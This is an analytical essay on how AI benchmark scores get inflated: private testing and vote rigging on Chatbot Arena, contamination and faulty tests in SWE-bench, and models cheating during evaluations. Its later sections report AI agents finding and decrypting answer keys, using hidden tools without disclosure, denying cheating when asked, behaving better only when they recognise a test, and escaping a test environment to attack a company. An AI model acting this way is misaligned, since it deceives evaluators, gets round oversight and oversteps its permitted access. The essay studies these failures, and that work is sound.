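*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them by collecting 5,800 match-ups from the live site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this wrongly, so the counts of unreleased models are approximate.

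*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants on Arena from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from any university. Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images had 16 more from Meta. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the one it liked. The abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

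Premise 2 is that developers can see or infer what earns points, and on Chatbot Arena they could see it directly. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer received each private variant's rating and a sample of up to 20 percent of the votes. Developers who ran their models on their own servers also saw every request that visitors sent to those models.

Large companies saw far more of these requests than anyone else. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. This is partly because Arena showed some models much more often. A single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34 percent of a day's match-ups, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3 percent.

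In a point-by-point reply, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The paper's total is close to Arena's, at 38.6 percent, but is split between open-weight models (29.7 percent) and fully open-source ones (8.9 percent). Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, which is a reasonable policy for a website but also gives the leading companies more data.

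The two sides disagree more seriously about whether every developer could test privately. Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere is an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the paper's authors. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. A university laboratory that did not know about the option would have gained little from it.

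### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points, roughly what 2,000 votes would give. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 averages about 2.0 standard errors, so the top-rated variant will score about 16 points above its true value on average. This gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from an average of 0.56 standard errors for the better of two to 2.25 for the best of fifty.

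Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the highest-scoring of many variants is exploiting that noise. But because the difference is within the noise, the experiment is little evidence of how large the effect gets with 27 variants.

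The paper's simulations give little indication of how large the gain is. One shows a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another shows about 50 points from testing 20. Both can be true only if the spread of scores among variants was about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is much more accurate than the paper's if luck is the only factor.

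The expected 16-point bonus from luck would disappear if Arena rated the winning variant again using only new votes. If Arena pooled the old and new votes, 2,000 new votes would halve the bonus to 8 points, and 18,000 would cut it to 1.6.

Real variants, however, differ in their appeal to voters. If their true appeal has a standard deviation of *t* points and the rating error has a standard deviation of *e* points, the highest-rated of 27 variants will appear to lead the average variant by about 2.0 × √(t² + e²) points. A fraction t² / (t² + e²) of that lead is real. The table shows the results for *e* = 8.

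| Spread of true appeal (t) | Apparent lead of the best of 27 | Part that lasts | Part that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | 34 | 26 | 8 |

A developer therefore gains more, and keeps more of the gain, when its variants differ widely. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. With so many votes, noise alone would not usually produce a 38-point gap, so some of the difference was probably real.

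Arena defends this kind of selection. It argues that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that early feedback from voters helps developers do that. The strength of this defence depends on why voters prefer one variant to another.

### Tuning to voters' taste

Voters can tell at a glance whether an answer is long, neatly laid out and friendly, but checking whether it is right may take an hour, or knowledge they don't have. The Next Web (2026) cites academic research suggesting that, without rigorous quality control, voting may favour "superficially appealing responses" over technically correct ones. A developer can appeal to voters by making a model's answers longer, adding headings and bullet points, or having the model praise the question.

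Even a weak preference of this sort can matter more than luck. If voters shown two equally good answers picked the longer one 55 percent of the time, a model that wrote longer answers than every rival would gain about 35 points, twice the bonus from choosing among 27 identical variants. Collecting more votes would measure the voters' preference more precisely but would not remove this advantage.

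Arena's data can help a developer learn this taste. To estimate how much it helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site. The three copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the comparisons. The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent is the paper's widely quoted gain of 112 percent, and it would be about 200 points on Arena's scale.

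Arena rejected the comparison because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. The researchers chose it because its rankings correlate 98.6 percent with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for models trained on this kind of request. The real gain on Arena could be much smaller than 200 points. Some gain still seems likely, partly because requests recur. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

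This gain is less clearly gaming. Singh and colleagues point out that the copies did no better on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent). They see this as a sign of *overfitting*, or learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. But a short round of training on conversations would hardly teach a model new facts, and a model that has seen thousands of real requests may simply have become better at handling them. The experiment didn't check whether the preferred answers were also more correct or more useful, so it can't show which explanation is right.

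Arena's main remedy is *style control*, which includes stylistic differences between the two answers in the Bradley–Terry formula. This estimates how much extra length, for example, sways voters in general, so that a model's rating reflects only the wins that length doesn't explain. The method is simple and probably removes some padding, but it can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and flattery is harder to measure than length. It can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to plain ratings for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

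The same technique has dealt with biases that nobody was trying to exploit. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the formula for each bias. This is some evidence against the claim in premise 4 that repairs fail, although a bias towards the left-hand answer does not adapt to a repair as a developer might.

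### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on LMArena's leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups so that people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site so it could be rated separately.

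In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by running different versions of the model on different tests. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

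LeCun's account agrees with what LMArena had already established about one of the scores, though he may not have been inclined to be kind to Meta. He was leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder describes the interview as generally harsh about Meta. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed other people's failure to reproduce the results to differences between cloud services. That could explain why the same model performed unevenly across services, but not why the leaderboard carried a different model.

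Using different models for different benchmarks is misleading even if none were trained on test questions, and LeCun's remark is not an admission that Meta's were. Suppose one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80. A company that reports 80 on both has measured each score correctly, but no customer can get one model that scores 80 on both.

Llama 4 is the clearest support for premise 3 in Arena's history. Its maker tuned one model to appeal to voters, and readers took that model's score as information about a different one. This is a single case, though, and LMArena identified the problem within days of release. Arena's current policy requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

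### Buying rank with votes

Fraudulent votes can raise a model's rating without any change to the model. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes, half of them wins, against opponents of equal strength. Another 100 fraudulent wins would raise its rating by about 11 points, as much as Arena estimates a developer would gain from testing 50 variants.

To rig votes for a model on Chatbot Arena, a cheat must first recognise its answers in blind comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A developer can hide a statistical watermark in its model's text, or a cheat can train a classifier to recognise the model's style. Both approaches are slow because the site had more than 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1 percent of match-ups. In the paper's improved method, the cheat also votes in the other 99 percent. Ratings depend on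 one another, so a vote against a close rival can help a model that isn't in the comparison. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

These were simulations and don't show that anyone has actually rigged Arena. The site has defences, including a test to keep out bots and a limit on votes from one internet address, and it strengthened them after the paper appeared. In July 2025 it improved a filter that discards conversations in which a user asks a model to identify itself. The filter affects fewer than 4 percent of votes. In September Arena began removing votes from people whose voting looks statistically abnormal. Cheats who vote honestly most of the time would be harder to catch, and neither the company nor its critics can know how many there are.

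### Arena in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025, and Arena has adopted some of them. They had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Requests change over time, but a retired model keeps the rating it earned on older requests. Arena now publishes a list of every model it retires. It also gives more weight to less frequent match-ups, to offset differences in how often models appear.

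Arena has not adopted the two recommendations that bear most directly on private testing, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer may test, for example to three at a time. Its April 2026 policy still lets developers test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't want. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged released models tested this way as "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" arrive, without specifying a number. Fresh votes correct for lucky scores, which were the smaller problem, but not for developers choosing variants that suit voters' taste, since new voters will presumably have the same taste.

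Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model, although it says it typically collects more. At 1,000 votes, the standard error of a model's score is about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would start about 22 points above its true score.

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Much of its value depends on selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the developers it ranks. Constantin reports that this service began only in September 2025. Selling to developers gives Arena a reason to keep the large ones happy, and they evidently like private testing, though the sales are not evidence that developers can pay for a higher rank.

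Arena has also begun to move away from votes. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes a shift from measuring human preference to measuring factual accuracy and the ability to carry out tasks. In November 2025 the company added a leaderboard based on the 5.5 percent of requests that seem to need expert knowledge, though the votes still come from whoever made the request, expert or not. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they behave during longer tasks, for example by how often users download the resulting files or have to ask again.

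Some of the new measures were poor proxies from the start. One, meant to show how well a model responds to correction, gave credit for fixing a mistake after a user complained. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while one that got things right the first time earned none. Another measure rewarded quick recovery from failed computer commands and gave nothing to models whose commands never failed. Arena revised both in the autumn of 2026, and many models changed rank after the second revision.

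On October 8 Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts how often a model takes unauthorised actions, misattributes statements or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. IT之家 reports that Arena, when announcing its funding, said that fixed benchmarks stop working once models notice they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Observing real use should reduce this problem, but developers will presumably try to improve their place on this list too, and a false claim that a user misses may never be counted.

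### Deceit, tuning and what a lay reader can detect

Deceit means getting readers to believe something the developer knows to be false, such as that the ranked model is the one they can download. Rigging votes is also deceit. Tuning a model until voters prefer its answers is different, because Arena openly asks people which answer they prefer. A model tuned this way is better for a reader who wants a pleasant chatbot, so its higher score isn't a distortion for them, but the increase may mean nothing to a reader who wants correct legal or medical information. Premise 3 can therefore be true for one reader and false for another reader of the same score.

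Arena permits developers to test several candidates privately and choose the best, which is an ordinary part of developing a product. But a reader who assumes that each score comes from a single attempt will be wrong, and she can't work out by how much because she doesn't know how many attempts there were.

The same difficulty arises when developers test their own models. Reiter (2025), a blogger on language technology, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter thinks OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

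Lay readers could have noticed the word "Experimental" in the name of the Llama 4 model, though they would not have known what it implied. They can also see the "preliminary" tag. They can detect some tuning to voters' taste by asking a highly ranked model about their own jobs, where they can tell a good answer from one that is only well presented. Expert graders do much the same thing more carefully. Lay readers cannot, however, see rigged votes or discarded variants.

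Specialists could not have seen these practices in the public table either. Singh and colleagues used their statistical skill to decide what to look for, but they write that most of their findings depended on collecting data from the site over time or on testing private variants of their own.

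## Leaked questions, faulty tests and models that cheat

Even when a developer enters a single model and accepts whatever score it gets, that score can be too high. The model's training data may contain test questions, answers or close variants of them, which is called *contamination*. The test may have a fault that gives credit for wrong answers. Or the model may cheat during the test, for example by looking up the published solution to a puzzle it should have worked out.

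Contamination can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on text from much of the public web, where benchmark authors often post their questions. The authors could prevent it by putting the questions behind a password, and the developers could prevent it by filtering them out. The people who built a faulty test are responsible for its faults, but a developer who notices a fault and trains a model to exploit it is gaming the benchmark. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model cheats. The developer trained the model, often by rewarding it for passing tests, but the evaluator may have left the answers where the model could find them and never prohibited their use.

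A buyer has little reason to care which of these happened or whether it was deliberate, since the score is misleading either way. Intent matters more for premise 3, that developers' pursuit of points causes the gap between scores and quality. A score that is wrong by accident is no evidence for that premise.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that academic researchers released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. The model writes a change, which is then checked with tests from the project that the model never sees. Some tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to show that nothing else broke.

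The weakness is that a programmer originally wrote those tests to check one particular fix. In one task, the code library scikit-learn ignores a setting the user has chosen. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. Three developers read each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This process removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the old set to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from removing hard tasks.

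SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark in model launches. By February 2026 the top score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that Landgrebe and Smith recount. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the audit found serious flaws in 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task left open. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

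The widely quoted figure of 59.4 percent is the share of those 138 hard tasks that were flawed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500. If the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 percent, and the best models were already within three points of that.

Test faults that reject correct answers lower scores on their own, but they can raise scores when combined with contamination, because a model that has seen the original fix can meet the hidden test's requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task description did not clearly specify. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six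 months.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes word for word, and Gemini could do it from a task's ID alone. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so the audit proves that answers leaked but doesn't show how much the leak raised scores. The Decoder points to a possible strategic motive for retiring the test, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, though OpenAI also published evidence against its own model.

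The experts' record here does not clearly support either side of the argument. The 93 developers had checked for these same two kinds of fault, and any one reader could veto a task, but dozens of flawed tasks still got through. The later reviewers caught them partly because thousands of failed attempts showed them where to look. OpenAI had warned of contamination at the launch in 2024, saying that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen the tasks.

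### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The top score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then examined separately. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

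The top score was therefore higher than the share of sound tasks. Even if the best model solved every sound task, at least 8 of its 80 points came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 14 by the engineers'. Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Many of the other points from broken tasks presumably came from those with strict or vague requirements, where a model guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

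SWE-Bench Pro also had leaked questions and models that cheated. In April, OpenAI wrote in a note on its own score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis stopped using the test to rank models before OpenAI withdrew its support, because some models were taking fixes from the projects' change histories.

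OpenAI did not name a successor this time. It asked for new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of tasks collected from old projects.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) concludes from the two reversals that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The article, dated November 2026, will appear in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the benchmark's authors did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should give a second score for that part.

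Companies' private benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. OpenAI reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what was in it. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recompute the scores without the broken tasks.

An audit trail would certainly help critics, but it is less clear that it would have helped buyers in this case. In 2024 OpenAI warned about contamination and released its reviewers' labels for every task they had screened, which is much of what Ganhotra asks for, yet companies kept quoting the percentage alone in sales presentations. Ganhotra's answer is that the trail should be published with the score wherever it appears. The trail would also need regular updates, because the reviewers in 2024 could not have known what a model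 from late 2025 would have memorized.

The second score is probably the most useful item for lay readers, who can see that 80 percent overall and 60 percent on the clean part is a bad sign. Such gaps can be large. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared models' performance on the questions most similar to their training data with their performance on those least similar. It found gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Some of that gap may exist because common kinds of problem are also easier. But it takes specialists to decide which tasks are clean and to interpret a list of hidden requirements. The proposal would therefore keep the public metric but make it depend on experts, which is the second half of premise 4.

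### Answers on the open web

Some benchmarks test web search, so they cannot keep models away from leaked answers. BrowseComp, for example, asks models to find information that is hard to locate online. Its answers have gradually appeared in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a model may come across them while searching.

In March 2026 Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's results on the test's 1,266 problems. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports 11 cases where the model's answer came from material about the benchmark itself. Nine were ordinary leaks. In the other two, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of its kind, according to the blog post *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), and the OECD, an organisation of mostly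 wealthy countries, added it to its public list of AI incidents.

When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Several copies of the model had worked together in that test. A single copy working alone found leaked answers about a quarter as often. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the difference to the larger amount of text the group processed. If that is right, leaks will become a bigger problem as developers give models more time and computing power to search.

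Whether the model cheated is debatable. The benchmark's task is to find an answer on the web, and the model found one there. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, shows how much can depend on such ambiguities. He told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its ability at chess. It used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. After he added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the difference is large. The lack of disclosure in the first 20 games is still troubling, because an evaluator who looked only at the results would have credited the model with 19 wins.

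### What the records of security tests contain

Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, is easier to judge. A model has to break into a practice system and recover a hidden string of text. It passes if it submits the right string, regardless of how it got it.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, examined how they got it. Kouremetis gave 23 of the puzzles to 22 models from seven developers under three sets of instructions, and recorded everything the models did in all 1,518 runs. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed in 41.5 percent of runs but solved the puzzle honestly in only 26.1 percent, so 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, and cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. Because the inflation varied so much between models, a ranking by pass rate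 favours those that cheat most.

When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. Even then, eight models passed some puzzles by cheating, and in four cases an instruction against cheating led to more of it.

Earlier audits had suggested that the problem was marginal. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the American standards agency, and another called Meerkat, which found cheating by only four models. The rates do not all have the same denominator.

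| Audit | Benchmark | Share of | Rate of cheating or leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Cybench | all records | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Cybench | successful attempts | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis, no instruction | Cybench | successful attempts | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis, no instruction | Cybench | all attempts | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis, strictest instruction | Cybench | all attempts | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, team of copies | BrowseComp | all problems | 0.87% |

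The gap between 3.4 and 37.1 percent is better explained by what Kouremetis's models could do and what he counted as cheating. His models could search the web, and he counted looking up a published solution as cheating even though the first set of instructions didn't forbid it. An auditor who studied models without web access, or who counted only broken rules, would have found much less. Kouremetis points out that Meerkat looked only at successful attempts and so missed models that tried to cheat and failed, but this can't explain the gap, since both figures are shares of successes. The 8.5 percent figure is safer because by then the models had explicit orders, though it is still far above NIST's.

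Detailed reading changed the estimate because the records contain evidence of cheating that the scores don't show. The reader also needs to know enough about security to distinguish a search for a general technique, which any professional would do, from a search for the solution to this particular puzzle, which defeats the purpose of the test. But experts did little of the reading, because the records contain about 168,000 messages. A language model read all of them first, a program searched for signs of cheating that the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The model that did the reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 under test. Expert judgement here took the form of written criteria that a machine mostly applied, rather than a specialist's free verdict.

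The honest rate of 26.1 percent probably understates the models' ability. A model that looked up a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway, as Claude did with eight of its 11 leaked BrowseComp problems. The models' true rate lies between 26.1 and 41.5 percent, and only a second run without access to the answers would narrow that range.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when the testers asked. DoNews' *英国AI安全研究所发现5款前沿模型存在作弊行为*, a machine-written news item, puts the cheating rates between 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

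### Lower rates in the newest models

On December 1, 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs over 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, against 14.1 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

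The margins of error are wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but they can't account for differences of this size. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its definition of cheating is broader than Kouremetis's and includes crossing boundaries at work, as when an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates are therefore a better measure of how a model behaves when given a job than of how far its benchmark scores are inflated.

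In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to changes in how it grades models during training. The company had a strong reason to act. In July, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while about 1,200 agents traded ideas for deceiving the automatic scorer.

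Part of the improvement may be confined to tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a researcher at Goodhart Labs, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The results, which peralice describes as very tentative, come from a single scenario. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a test that the model recognises is a poor guide to how often it cheats in real work.

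The same result is partly reassuring for benchmark scores, because a model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested will earn its points more honestly. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 exploited known grading flaws in a coding task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Training against cheating can also backfire. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

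### How far this weakens premise 3

According to Premise 3, scores will diverge from quality as long as developers compete for points. Competition did not ease in 2026, yet the newest models from two of the leading companies appear to cheat less than their predecessors. The likely reason is that cheating annoys customers. An agent that fakes a result in a test may also fake one in a customer's accounts, so a developer that tolerates cheating loses sales. Here commercial pressure discourages inflated scores as well as encouraging them, which makes it hard to argue that gaming must always get worse.

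No such pressure works against contamination. A model that has memorized an old bug fix is no worse at its job, so customers never notice, and the developer gains a few points by filtering its training data a little less carefully. This can happen without anyone deciding to cheat, if the incentive makes people slow to look for a problem whose discovery would lower their own score. OpenAI did look and published what it found, but only after the benchmark had been a standard feature of product launches for 18 months.

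SWE-bench Verified also gives premise 3 less support than its retirement suggests. The top score rose from about 33 to 81 percent, and OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release. Most of the known problems affect the last part of that rise. This fits the weak reading better than the strong one, since the score was informative for much of the time the benchmark was in use, then stopped being informative without any notice on the leaderboard.

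Gray Swan's cheating rate may soon face the same pressure. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Such a race would make the rate a target. The company keeps its scenarios private, so they are hard to memorise, but a developer could still lower its rate by training models to behave well whenever a task looks like a test.

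## Benchmark saturation as a separate cause

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models learn to answer nearly everything on it, even without leaks, faulty tests or cheating. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021. By January 2025 leading models were getting more than 90 percent of it right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, a later and harder version, among 14 "legacy" tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

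If scores on a benchmark rose because the models improved, premise 3 is false for that benchmark, since scores and quality rose together. The buyer still can't use a saturated benchmark to compare models. Public tests would keep saturating even if every developer were honest, so a benchmark's retirement does not show that it was gamed.

### What counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the maximum possible score. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The definition of saturation doesn't require models to match human performance, since they can exceed it and still differ from one another.

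One study of 60 language benchmarks measured saturation by dividing the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's standard error, which gives a ratio *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate standard error. The usual formula for a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), but they replace *n* with its square root so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. If the top three models score 68, 64 and 60 percent on a 1,000-question test, the usual formula makes the 8-point gap between first and third 3.7 standard errors, and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the test counts as having only about 32 questions, the gap shrinks to 0.67 standard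 errors, and the index is 0.64, just short of "high" saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18 percent stayed in the same band out of five. The usual formula can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is probably too high, although that formula ignores noise from prompts and grading.

The index also treats the top score as the ceiling. If five models all scored 30 percent, the index would be 1, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

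The study provides weaker evidence about causes. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5 versus 42.9 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly an artifact of the formula, which includes *n*. Private tests did no better than public ones, but the sample contained only four private tests, too few to suggest that leaks are not the main cause of saturation. Tests that experts put together seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, which modestly supports the idea that specialists make better tests.

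### Telling improvement from gaming

A leaderboard on which every model scores 95 percent looks the same whether the models learned the subject or memorised the answers. The most direct check is to write fresh questions of the same kind. Suppose a new model scores 90 on the public test and 70 on the fresh one. The fresh questions might be harder, but testing an older model, trained before either set existed, can help to rule that out. If the older model scores 50 on both, the two sets are about equally hard, and roughly 20 of the new model's points come from exposure to the public test.

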